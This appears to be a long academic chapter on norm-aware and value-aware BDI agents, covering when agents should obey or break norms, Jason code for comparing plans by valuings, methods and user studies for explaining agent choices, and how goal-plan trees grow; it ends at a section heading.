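Bratman argued that intentions are useful because they settle what an agent will do, but an agent that checks its values at every step may never settle on a goal. The risk is greatest when the agent chooses goals by how far each value falls short, because progress on a goal makes it less urgent. Suppose health is 30 points short and tidiness is 28, and an hour's work on either adds 3 points. After an hour on health, the shortfalls are 27 and 28, so the agent switches to tidiness. After an hour on tidiness, they are 27 and 25, so it switches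 back. If each switch takes an hour of preparation, the agent will spend half its time preparing.

Criado and colleagues' main example shows that an existing commitment can have little effect on what an agent does. A firefighter agent intends, to degree 1, to continue a rescue, but a norm requires it to leave if the building becomes too dangerous. It expects a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it wants both outcomes equally. From this it calculates a willingness to obey the norm of 0.13, which is above its threshold of 0.05. It therefore abandons the rescue, even though its new desire to leave has a degree of only 0.04.

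Leaving may well be right when the agent's life is at risk. But with the paper's formula, a 40% chance of saving the victim would lower the agent's willingness to leave to 0.048, and it would stay. At 35%, its willingness would be 0.074, and it would leave. If the agent repeated the calculation at every step while its estimate moved between 35% and 40%, it would keep switching between leaving and staying while the building burned.

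One response is for the agent to reconsider only when a value falls below a threshold, roughly as in Battaglino and colleagues' violation conditions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack's override is similar, since it reopens a settled question only when something important comes up. A single threshold can still cause switching if the value hovers around it, so it's better to have one threshold for adopting a goal and another for dropping it. In the example of health and tidiness, the agent could keep its current goal until the value it serves is less than 10 points short, unless another value is more than 50 points short. Under this rule, it would work on health for seven hours and switch once.

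A programmer can also require a new option to beat the current intention by a margin. The firefighter might leave only if its willingness to obey is above 0.1, and go back in only if that willingness falls below 0. It would then leave when the chance of saving the victim dropped below about 30% and return only if the chance rose above 50%. Between these figures it would keep doing whatever it was doing, so it would sometimes continue with the worse option.

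The most stable arrangement is for the agent to consult values only when adopting a goal, and for the programmer to write the important exceptions into the conditions for dropping it. The care robot could drop the goal of informing the daughter as soon as her father withdraws his consent, even in the middle of a message, but ignore every other change until it has informed her. This works only for exceptions that the programmer anticipated.

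These replies are compatible, and different values probably need different ones. Consent and physical safety can change within seconds, and a mistake about either can be impossible to undo, so the robot should check them before every action. The user's savings and general fitness change slowly, so checking them once a day would be enough.

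## Deciding whether to obey a norm

The firefighter agent can only obey the norm and leave, or break it and stay. Everyday norms usually allow more options. Suppose a commuter's agent plans to take the train, where passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. It can buy a ticket, ride without one, or take the car. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, argue that a norm-aware agent must be able to add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, break a norm knowingly, and switch to another plan because of a norm.

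A norm-aware agent that rides without a ticket breaks the norm knowingly, since it does so only after comparing the ticket price with the fine. An ordinary BDI agent with no information about tickets will also ride without one, because it doesn't know that it needs one.

### Suppressed plans, priorities and partial bans

One of the earlier designs, by Meneguzzi and Luck (2009), adds a goal for each obligation and suppresses the plans that a prohibition rules out. Its agents can't decide to break a norm.

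Alechina, Dastani and Logan's *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012) presents N-2APL, a language in which agents can choose whether to obey a norm. An agent may accept a sanction if, for example, meeting an obligation would make an important goal unachievable. When there isn't time for every goal and norm, the agent looks for the best schedule. Priorities are strict, so one goal or norm outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected N-2APL to a second language for programming the organisation that issues the norms. N-Jason added deadlines and priorities to Jason, and N-Jason agents can act on norms they first encounter while running.

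*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) objects that suppressing a whole plan restricts an agent more than the norm requires. In its example, a flood plan closes off a high-risk area, evacuates everyone to a second area and sends in emergency services from a third. A norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. An agent that suppressed the whole plan would leave people in the flood. The paper's design, ν-BDI, excludes only the versions of the plan whose destination is unsafe. If the agent can't otherwise achieve its goal, it can use utilities to choose which norms to break. The agent predicts violations by assuming that every action succeeds, which seems optimistic for an evacuation.

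According to Winikoff and colleagues' comparison, none of these designs can comply with a norm by adding steps to a plan, and all need a modified platform. The first point seems a little harsh on the 2009 design, since a new goal of having a ticket would lead the agent to buy one. But that goal would not be tied to the point in the journey where the agent needs the ticket, and the agent would not consider the ticket's cost when choosing between the train and the car.

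### Turning a rule into a small tree

Winikoff and colleagues' method starts with writing the norm in five parts, a format they take from Crawford and Ostrom's 1995 work on institutions. The table shows these parts for the ticket rule and for the ban on private cars in the loading bay outside the commuter's office.

| Part | Ticket | Loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A passenger | The driver of a private car |
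| Must or must not | Must | Must not |
| What | Have a valid ticket | Park in the bay |
| When | When riding public transport | At any time |
| Or else | Pay a fine | Pay 60 euros |

The last part is usually itself a norm. A passenger without a ticket must pay the fine, but could refuse that too. The sequence ends with a punishment that someone can impose by force.

The programmer then turns the norm into a goal with three plans. In the ticket example, one plan violates the norm by doing nothing, one complies by buying a ticket, and one does nothing because the norm doesn't apply to this traveller. The norm's "who" part supplies the plans' context conditions, so the first two plans are for passengers and the third is for everyone else.

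Next, the programmer links this small tree to the agent's main goal-plan tree. The "when" part shows roughly where the link belongs, and the exact place depends on where the agent can comply. If it can buy tickets online, the link can go at the start of the train plan. If only the station sells them, the link has to go later. In Jason, a link can be a single extra sub-goal. Slightly simplified, the code looks like this:

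```
+!get_to_work : best(gtw, p4)
   <- !norm1; !goto(station); !board(train);
      !wait(arrived); !disembark.

+!norm1 : passenger & best(upt, p5)     <- true.
+!norm1 : passenger & best(upt, p6)     <- !buy_ticket.
+!norm1 : not passenger & best(upt, p7) <- true.
```

The first plan is the train journey, with the sub-goal `norm1` inserted before the trip to the station. The other three are for violating the norm, complying with it and noting that it doesn't apply. A body of `true` means the agent does nothing. The labels `p4` to `p7` identify the plans, and `gtw` and `upt` identify the decisions they belong to.

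For a "must not" norm, the programmer moves the forbidden action into the small tree. Winikoff and colleagues' example is a ban on phone calls on public transport. The programmer replaces every call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm. The agent makes the call if it chooses to violate the norm or if the norm doesn't apply, and it complies by doing nothing.

Complying by doing nothing works for an optional phone call but not for the loading bay. If the agent obeyed the parking ban this way, the program would carry on as if the car were parked. Because doing nothing is free, the loading-bay plan would also look free, which would give the agent a reason to choose it over the garage. A programmer could fix both problems by making the complying plan drive on to the garage and giving it the garage's price.

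Bans on states are harder to handle than bans on actions. To obey "Do not be on a train without a ticket", an agent would have to predict which of its plans lead to that state, which BDI platforms don't normally do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest banning the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket. They say this often works but isn't equivalent to the original ban. For example, a passenger who boards with a ticket and then loses it breaks the original ban but not the replacement.

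### Finding a plan that no other plan beats

The agent compares its options by their valuings, which are the good and bad properties of each option. Driving is fast and has a medium cost, while the train has a medium speed and is sustainable. In the norm's tree, violating the norm leads to the expected fine and a loss of reputation. Complying means paying for a ticket, which is marked as money spent on a public good. The link passes these valuings up to the train plan, so the agent considers the ticket and the fine before it decides how to travel.

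The programmer also writes a preference relation, `pref`, which must be irreflexive and free of cycles, like the preference rules described earlier. Winikoff and colleagues then define the best plan in a single Jason rule. The same definition is easier to follow as three shorter rules:

```
usable(Goal, P, Val) :- plan(Goal, P, Cond) & Cond & v(P, Val).

beaten(Goal, P, Val) :- usable(Goal, Q, Better) & Q \== P
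                        & pref(Better, Val).

best(Goal, P) :- usable(Goal, P, Val) & not beaten(Goal, P, Val).
```

A plan `P` is usable for a goal if its context condition `Cond` holds and it has a valuing `Val`. Another usable plan `Q` beats it if the agent prefers `Q`'s valuing to `Val`, and `P` is best if no plan beats it. If several plans are best, Jason takes the first one in the file. The programmer doesn't need to change Jason itself, but adds `best` to the context condition of each plan that needs it and adds beliefs that list the plans, their conditions and their valuings.

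Jason evaluates `best` every time it looks for a plan, because `best` is part of the context condition. If the train journey fails and the agent tries the goal again, it consults its preferences again. In Cranefield and colleagues' design, the agent does so only if the programmer makes it call the solver again.

Under this definition, a plan without a valuing can never be best. If somebody adds a plan for cycling to work but forgets its valuing, the condition `v(P, Val)` fails and the agent never cycles.

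### Buying a ticket, riding without one, or driving

In Winikoff and colleagues' example, a ride-share costs 3, driving costs 2, a ticket costs 1, and the expected fine for travelling without a ticket is 1.5. The expected fine combines the actual fine with the chance of getting caught. The researchers don't require the agent to multiply the two, since people rarely do.

The agent prefers the faster option and uses cost to break ties. If it values sustainability, it counts a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. It also multiplies the price of the ticket by a number *a*, which is below 1 if the agent values paying for public goods and 1 or more if it doesn't. With slow as 0, medium as 1 and fast as 2, an agent that values sustainability has these options:

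| Option | Adjusted speed | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-share | 2 | 3 |
| Drive | 2 | 2 |
| Train without a ticket | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 |
| Train with a ticket | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 × *a* |
| Walk (if near enough) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

Walking scores worst on speed and the other four options tie, so the agent chooses among those four by cost. If *a* is 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, so the agent buys one. If *a* is 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent rides without one.

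The agent switches between buying a ticket and riding without one when *a* is 1.5. An agent that is neutral about public goods, for which *a* is 1, buys a ticket because the fare is lower than the expected fine. At these prices, an agent rides without a ticket only if it dislikes paying for public transport enough to count each euro of the fare as more than 1.50 euros. If the railway halves its inspections, the expected fine drops to 0.75. The neutral agent then stops buying tickets, but an agent with an *a* of 0.5 still buys them.

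At these prices, an agent that values sustainability never drives. Driving costs 2, while the train costs at most 1.5 because the agent can always risk the fine. To show the norm changing an agent's plan, Winikoff and colleagues make driving cheaper than both the ticket and the fine. If driving costs 0.8 and *a* is 1, an agent that doesn't know about the ticket rule thinks the train is free and takes it. An agent that knows the rule compares 0.8 for driving with 1 for the ticket and 1.5 for the fine, and drives. The rule therefore moves a commuter who values sustainability from the train into a car, which is probably an unintended effect.

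An agent that doesn't value sustainability, by contrast, drives if it has a car, because the train is now slower than driving. If it has no car, it pays 3 for a ride-share, although the train would cost at most 1.5. This agent ranks speed strictly above cost, so no fine affects its choice.

The loss of reputation appears among the valuings for violating the norm, but it has no effect either, because the preference relation in the example uses only speed and cost. This is a pity, since Winikoff and colleagues argue for valuings partly on the ground that people care about being good citizens and fear the embarrassment of getting caught. If the loss of reputation counted as 0.6, riding without a ticket would cost 2.1, and the agent with an *a* of 2 would buy a ticket after all.

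### One scenario and four changes

In the first of the evaluation's two parts, Winikoff and colleagues run the commuter in six situations. They show that in three of these it buys a ticket, rides without one or drives, as intended. In the other three, one agent drives because sustainability doesn't matter to it, another takes a ride-share because it has no car, and the third is a traveller to whom the norm doesn't apply.

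The second part changes the scenario in four ways and describes what a programmer would have to rewrite. To exempt children under five, and people aged 65 or over outside peak hours, the programmer has to redefine `passenger`. If the railway changes where it sells tickets, the programmer only has to move the link.

Concession tickets take more work because a passenger who uses one must also carry a card proving they are entitled to it. The new norm needs four plans, since a passenger can now break it either by travelling without a ticket or by using a concession ticket without the card. In the old code, only the link and the definition of `passenger` change.

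The last change lets the commuter agent work from home, subject to norms such as a limit of three days a week. Once the agent has used its three days, it sets off for the office. If the journey fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, it works from home and breaks the limit, because being on time matters more to it than keeping to the limit.

This is reasonable evidence that the method works on a small example and that its parts are fairly separate. But the researchers chose the changes themselves, and no other programmer tried to make them. They haven't built a larger system or measured how much the comparisons slow an agent down, and they list both as future work. The agent also can't take on a new norm while running. The programmer has to read the main tree to find every place where a norm applies, which is easy with four ways of getting to work but could be slow with hundreds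 of plans.

### The ambulance and the bollards

All this work assumes that an agent should sometimes break a norm. Many designers would rather make violations impossible by removing the forbidden actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue against this with an example adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A town bans vehicles from a park to keep the people in it safe, and puts up bollards to enforce the ban. When somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards keep the ambulance out, which endangers a person the ban was meant to protect.

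Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A norm exists to promote certain values.
2. Its authors can't foresee every situation in which it will apply.
3. In some unforeseen situations, obeying the norm will damage the values it exists to promote, or more important ones.
4. An agent that can't break the norm, or can't tell when to break it, will then do the wrong thing.
5. Agents that act in the real world should therefore be able to reason about the values behind their norms.

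The town could have written a better rule, with an exception for ambulances. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that exceptions help, but say that no list of them will be complete. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in thinking that a sensible person works out a hard case from first principles and then remembers the answer as a new exception. An agent could do the same, adding each justified violation to the rule as an exception.

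They also want agents to choose how to break a norm, and illustrate this with the British rule of driving on the left. A stationary obstacle blocks a driver's lane and another car is approaching. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lanes or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations. If the first driver continues or slows down, the car hits the obstacle. Stopping is safe but makes no progress. Changing lanes works if the other driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if the other driver continues or slows down. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Most people would stop and obey the rule. If no car is approaching, however, changing lanes is both safe and quick, so the driver should break the rule by changing lanes rather than by mounting the pavement.

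The first four steps are convincing, but the example doesn't fully support the fifth. The designers of the traffic model listed its states and actions in advance, just as legislators did for the traffic law. An agent with this model can use its values to handle a combination of obstacles and cars that nobody considered. But it can't represent a flooded road, so it can't reason about one, whatever its values.

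### When a fine becomes a price

The most common worry about such agents is that they will break any norm when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. Suppose the commuter's garage costs 12 euros and one in ten drivers who use the loading bay gets the 60-euro fine. The bay then costs 6 euros on average, so an agent that compares costs will park there every day. The calculation leaves out the delivery driver who has to unload in the street. If many commuters use the same program, it will send them all to the bay, which will be full by half past eight.

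In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016) distinguish two purposes of a sanction. Some sanctions are charges, like a library fine, which make a violation acceptable to whoever issued the norm. If the loading-bay fine were a charge, the commuter's agent would be doing nothing wrong. Other sanctions are deterrents, which rely on the agent's self-interest and so work only if the agent expects someone to enforce them. An agent that expects to escape punishment may break the norm for no good reason.

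The ticket example is open to this objection even when the agent values public goods. The multiplier *a* can make the ticket seem cheaper, but it can't make buying one better than travelling free. If the railway stopped inspections, the expected fine would fall to zero, and the agent with an *a* of 0.5 would compare 0.5 with 0 and stop buying tickets. Even with an *a* of 0, the two options would tie, and Jason would take the first plan in the file, which in the published code breaks the norm.

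Kant held that an action that conforms to the law has moral worth only if the agent does it for the sake of the law. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that this may not matter for machines, as long as they conform. But an agent that buys tickets only to avoid a fine stops buying them when there are no inspectors. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that existing measures of compliance can't tell whether people obey a norm because they have internalised it or because they fear the sanction. With a BDI agent, a tester can set the fine to zero and check whether the agent still obeys.

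### Higher fines, better preferences and hard limits

The simplest reply is to raise the fine. If one driver in ten gets caught, a fine above 120 euros makes the garage cheaper than the bay. But the higher fine also deters a driver who ought to use the bay because a passenger is injured. The town could cancel the fine in such cases, but only if it agrees that the violation was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela could not count on that agreement.

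A better reply is that the objection applies to the preferences in the ticket example, not to the method. Winikoff and colleagues let the programmer write any preference relation without cycles. For example, the programmer can always rank complying above violating, unless violating protects somebody's safety. An agent with this relation buys a ticket even when there are no inspectors, but still uses the loading bay for an injured passenger, provided the programmer has given the plans a valuing for safety.

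In Bench-Capon and Modgil's own, similar proposal, agents rank values and weigh an action's effects on other people as well as on themselves. The proposal includes a condition from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, that an agent should not rank its own lesser values above the more important values of others. This condition forbids the commuter from blocking an ambulance to save 6 euros. It is less clear whether it forbids using the bay on a quiet morning when nobody seems to need it, since every commuter could reason that way and one of them will be wrong. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish them, so good values may not be enough without some enforcement.

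Ajmeri and colleagues hold that people and their agents may deviate from a norm if they can justify it. A program could apply this by recording its reason for each violation. The town might cancel the fine if the recorded reason was that the passenger was bleeding, but not if it was that the garage costs 12 euros. A single violation may mean little, but if many agents record the same good reason, the town has evidence that its rule needs an exception. Their paper is a research agenda, so nobody has yet tested whether such records would improve the rules.

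An agent that decides for itself whether to obey a norm must judge its situation correctly, and for some norms a single misjudgement would be too serious. Suppose a care robot must not exceed the prescribed dose of a medicine. If the programmer lets the robot weigh this norm like any other, a wrong belief about the user's pain could lead it to give a fatal dose. The programmer can instead delete the plan that violates the norm, so that the robot cannot break it whatever its preferences.

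This hard limit has the same problem as the bollards, because the robot can't give an extra dose even when the user needs one. The programmer can reduce the problem by keeping the violating plan but adding a context condition that a doctor has authorised the dose. The robot then leaves the judgement to a person, which works if the doctor responds in time. Hard limits make most sense where a wrong violation would do severe and permanent harm and legitimate exceptions are rare. The norm of buying a train ticket meets neither condition, so an agent can reasonably weigh it.

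Deleting a plan from the norm's tree is also reliable only if the programmer has linked every relevant plan to the norm. If the programmer overlooks one plan in which the robot hands out medicine, the robot won't check the norm when it uses that plan, so the limit won't apply. A separate check on every dose, just before the robot dispenses it, would catch this mistake.

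## Explaining a choice by the values behind it

A driver who parks in a loading bay because a passenger is bleeding can explain this to a traffic warden. If an agent made the decision, somebody will want it to explain why. Cranefield and colleagues gave explanation as one of their main reasons for using values. Written values should make the agent's explanations truthful, because the agent used those values to compare its options. They should also help users predict what the agent will do.

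These claims need different kinds of evidence. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model's stated reasons match its choices, but anyone can check a BDI agent's reasons against its program. Showing whether users can predict the agent requires tests with users.

### Why bad coffee?

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe a program that answers questions of the form "Why did you do X?". They follow the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues that people explain their actions by desires, beliefs and valuings. Their example is Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. A goal tree contains his three options, each with a condition and an annotation for quality, cost and distance.

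| Option | Usable if | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None |
| Ann's office | Ann is there | Good | None |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

The distances depend on where Jo starts. He cares most about quality, then about money, and least about distance.

Suppose Ann is out, a staff card is available and Jo has money. He goes to the shop, and somebody asks why. The program checks its record of his actions to make sure that he did go there, since otherwise the question makes no sense. It then collects reasons from the tree:

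1. At the choice between the three options, it takes the condition that made the shop usable (Jo had money) and any condition that ruled out another option (Ann was not in her office).
2. The kitchen was usable too, so the program adds that Jo preferred the shop. It compares the two annotations and finds that the shop's coffee is better.
3. It looks for later actions that this one made possible. Jo had to be at the shop to get coffee there.
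4. It adds the goal that the action served, which was to get coffee from the shop. It leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee because that is less informative.

In plain English, the answer is: "I had money, and Ann was not in her office. The shop's coffee is better than the kitchen's, and quality matters most to me. I needed to be at the shop to get coffee there, and I wanted coffee from the shop." If Jo had first gone to Ann's office and not found her, the program would add that he had tried to get coffee there and failed. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the tree.

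The wording depends on how the attributes rank. Suppose quality and price matter equally, distance matters less, and Jo starts near the shop. The program then explains that the shop is better on quality and distance. This is true, but it leaves out price, even though the shop is the only option that costs money. If Jo chooses the kitchen instead, the program gives a more balanced explanation, that the kitchen's coffee is worse but was cheaper and closer.

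### What people preferred

Winikoff and colleagues report a survey of 109 people, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, about the coffee example. They split the participants at random into three groups. Each group saw Jo make a different choice and ranked five explanations of it:

- a valuing with a belief, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"
- a vague valuing, "This is the best possible coffee available"
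- a specific valuing, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"
- beliefs alone
- a goal with the beliefs that made the action possible.

People preferred the specific valuing and the valuing with a belief to the other three explanations. The vague valuing ranked last except in the group that saw Jo go to the shop with the best coffee. Two of the three groups preferred the valuing with a belief to the specific valuing, so valuings alone were not quite enough to explain the choice.

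*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different example, in which a phone assistant buys its owner a bus ticket home. This surprises the owner, who usually walks or cycles. The 74 participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, then ranked them. "Links" are reasons such as needing to be at the shop.

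| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuings | 1 |
| Beliefs, valuings, desires and links | Joint 2 |
| Valuings only | Joint 2 |
| Beliefs only | Joint 4 |
| Beliefs and desires | Joint 4 |

In a statistical model of the survey responses, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link cut the odds by about two thirds, but only the longest explanation had one, so people may have disliked the length rather than the link. The figure of 11 also calls for some caution, because the survey covered only five of the fifteen possible combinations of the four ingredients.

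Earlier researchers often limited explanations to a single belief or goal. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that such explanations are too short. In their ranking, the explanation with only valuings did as well as the one with all four ingredients, which suggests that content matters more than length.

Both surveys mainly measured which explanations people liked. Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked participants whether they trusted the assistant because it could explain itself. But each participant had seen all five explanations, so we can't tell from the answers which explanations produced the trust. The answers correlated moderately (0.46) with participants' general trust in technology.

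Neither survey asked participants to predict what the agent would do next, though this would be easy to test. Researchers could show people several of the assistant's choices with explanations, then ask whether it will buy a ticket on a day when the bicycle is available and the owner is in no hurry. The participants also couldn't tell whether an explanation was true. "The bus was fastest" would have been just as believable if the assistant had chosen the bus because that plan came first in its file.

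### Why this instead of that?

Someone who asks why an agent did something often has a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the coffee program to answer questions of the form "Why did you do X instead of Y?". The program's answers leave out reasons that don't help distinguish X from Y.

Suppose the agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the program returns six reasons: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks the contrastive question of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program returns only two: it had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations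 on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer.

He then tested the explanations on people in six scenarios, three involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently about trust.

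Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. Preferences were less consistent, and people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. People given contrastive explanations rated their own understanding of the system higher in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be chance. Winikoff didn't test whether they could predict the system's behaviour.

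Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none, which is more troubling for the whole approach. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

A good explanation should make people trust a system less if it chose for bad reasons. But Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence was probably unwarranted. The study also can't show whether explanations help people notice a bad choice.

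A contrastive explanation can also address the wrong alternative. In one pancake scenario, the program explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation here, probably because they had never expected the robot to throw the pancake. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative.

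### Finding the reason in a log

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions from a log of the agent's run. In their main example, a household robot orders five beers, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the order.
2. It searches the plan library for a plan that includes getting a beer from the fridge. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan that ran.
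3. It lists the conditions that only the alternative plan requires. Here there is one, that beer is available in the fridge.
4. It searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false.

The event is the moment at the fridge when the robot stopped believing there was beer inside, so the owner learns when and why the alternative became impossible.

Ex-Plan needs a timestamped log of every change in the agent's beliefs and goals, every plan selection and every action. It also needs the full text of each plan, a way to link each action to the plan that produced it, and a plan library that doesn't change during the run. Davies and Esfandiari tried Ex-Plan on the beer robot, a cleaning robot that skips a crowded room, and a car that changes its route because of traffic. Ex-Plan found the relevant events in all three, but they didn't show the explanations to users.

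The method works when the alternative was impossible. But people will often want to know why a value-aware agent rejected an alternative that was possible. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the log would then also have to record why the agent chose one usable plan over another.

Putting the agent's preferences into the context conditions doesn't solve this. The norm-aware commuter drives only if the rule `best` picks the driving plan. If it takes the train, Ex-Plan could report at most that driving wasn't best, without mentioning speed, cost or sustainability. Ex-Plan might not find even that, because Jason works out `best` from other beliefs and the log may contain no event that made it false.

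### When the stated reason is the real one

The coffee program assumes that an agent chose the usable option it most preferred. This holds if the agent selects plans by its annotations, but not if it uses Jason's default order. If a programmer adds annotations to an ordinary Jason agent only to explain its choices, the agent will report that it chose the shop for the quality of the coffee, when it actually chose it because the plan for the shop came first in the file.

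In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues avoid this problem with an explainer for Jason agents that cites a preference only if the program has separate information about preferences. Otherwise, it cites the plans earlier in the file whose conditions failed. It also records when each reason applied, so a robot that picks up rubbish twice can give a different explanation each time. They have built a working prototype, but in their example they translated the agent's run into the explainer's format by hand.

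Even an explanation that follows the choice rule exactly can't justify the annotations themselves. The coffee program can report that the kitchen's coffee is bad, but not why, because it stores only somebody's verdict. This hardly matters for coffee, but a user who hears that the care robot drove to the local pizzeria for the sake of sustainability may well ask why that counts as sustainable. The program can report only that a programmer gave the plan 7 points. The programmer could store a note with each number, recording who chose it and why. Users would then know whose judgment to challenge, although the number might still be wrong.

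A weighted sum causes a different problem, because several values may contribute to the result and none of them may be enough to explain it. Take the second of the five dinners worked out earlier, when the care robot serves the frozen meal instead of the local pizza. These are the differences between the two meals' squared shortfalls:

| Value | Better meal | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Local pizza | 900 |
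| Wealth | Frozen meal | 611 |
| Health | Frozen meal | 507 |
| Sustainability | Frozen meal | 386.75 |

The explanation "I chose the frozen meal because it is healthier" is misleading, since health alone would not have outweighed the user's desire for pizza. Health and sustainability together would not have outweighed it either, because they add up to only 893.75. The shortest adequate explanation includes wealth and one other value. For example, the robot could tell the user that the frozen meal is cheaper and healthier, and that these two advantages together outweighed the desire for pizza.

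With more values, there may be no short explanation. Suppose an agent has ten values, and one option is better by 10 points on each of nine but worse by 85 on the tenth. Any eight of the advantages add up to 80, which is less than 85, so an adequate explanation has to cite all nine. Given how people reacted to full explanations in Winikoff's study, a list of nine reasons might make them trust the agent less.

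Knowing the agent's values may also not be enough to predict its choices. The care robot's targets and saliences stayed the same for all five dinners, but its choice of meal changed. A user would have needed to know the current shortfalls to predict that it would serve toast. A robot that strictly ranked health first would be much easier to explain and predict, because it would serve the frozen meal every time. A designer who wants short and truthful explanations therefore has a reason to use a ranking, even if a weighted sum would choose better dinners.

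## Size, upkeep and situations the designer did not foresee

When a care robot only chooses among four meals, a person can check its choices by hand. A robot that people would want at home would also handle medicines, visitors, laundry and phone calls, perhaps for years. Whether value-based choice still works at that size depends on how many combinations the program has to compare, how many numbers somebody has to write, where those numbers come from, and what the robot does in a situation that nobody foresaw. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a program may find the highest-scoring plan in a millisecond but use the wrong numbers to score it.

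### How fast a goal-plan tree grows

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, count the complete ways in which an agent can achieve a goal. Suppose that every goal has *j* usable plans, that every plan above the lowest level has *k* sub-goals, and that the tree has *d* levels of goals. The number of ways is then

$$n(d) = j \times n(d-1)^k, \qquad n(1) = j$$

The ways of achieving a plan's sub-goals multiply because the plan needs all of them, while the ways of carrying out a goal's *j* plans add up because the goal needs only one. The table shows the result for two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, assuming that the programmer annotates only the lowest-level plans, each with one number for each of four values.

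| Levels of goals | Plans | Lowest-level plans | Numbers to write | Complete ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 42 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| 4 | 170 | 128 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 682 | 512 | 2,048 | 2,147,483,648 |

Going from four levels to five takes four times as many numbers but multiplies the combinations by 65,536, from 32,768 to about two billion. A computer can add up the smaller number of combinations in well under a second, but adding up two billion before every decision would be too much for most agents.

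Real goal-plan trees are less regular. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a prototype that Daimler built with BDI agents to run business processes. It had about 60 goals and 85 plans, and could succeed in 294,912 different ways. It was an ordinary BDI system without values, and even that was hard to find because many reports on industrial BDI applications leave out the details of the tree. The evidence on value-aware plan selection comes from much smaller programs, such as one that chooses a single meal and one that plans a commute. Neither program's method has been tried on a tree the size of Daimler's.

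### When the agent can settle each branch separately

An agent can find the best complete way without comparing them all if it can settle each branch of the tree separately. It can do this if each lowest-level plan has a single score, a weighted sum of its effects, and no choice restricts any other. The agent starts at the bottom and keeps the better of the two plans for each goal. It then adds up the winners' scores to get the score of the plan above, and continues upwards. The four-level tree has 85 goals, so 85 comparisons are enough to find the best of the 32,768 ways. This works because each plan adds the same amount to the total whatever else the agent does.

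When an agent scores plans by squared shortfalls, choosing the best option for each sub-goal separately may not produce the best plan. Suppose health and wealth are equally salient and each 10 points short of their targets, and a plan has two sub-goals. For each sub-goal, the agent can add either 10 to health or 9 to wealth. Health is the better choice for one sub-goal alone, because it reduces the sum of squared shortfalls to 0² + 10² = 100, while wealth reduces it to 10² + 1² = 101. But if the agent chooses health both times, the sum stays at 100, because health has already reached its target. Choosing health once and wealth once reduces it to 0² + 1² = 1.

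The program can still save some work by discarding dominated options within each branch, since including one never makes a complete plan better. But it has to carry all the other options up the tree, and few options are dominated when there are many values.

Linked choices, such as choosing a meal and cooking it, cause a separate problem even for a plain weighted sum. Each branch needs a best answer for every combination of settings of the variables that link it to the rest of the tree. Five such variables with three settings each would require up to 243 answers per branch.

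Cranefield and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, which took about a quarter of a second for the four meals. Such a solver can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one, so its running time needn't grow as fast as the numbers in the last column of the table, though how fast it would grow is unknown. A cautious programmer could call the solver only for goals where values conflict, and leave choices like which cupboard to open first to Jason's default order.

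### After a plan fails

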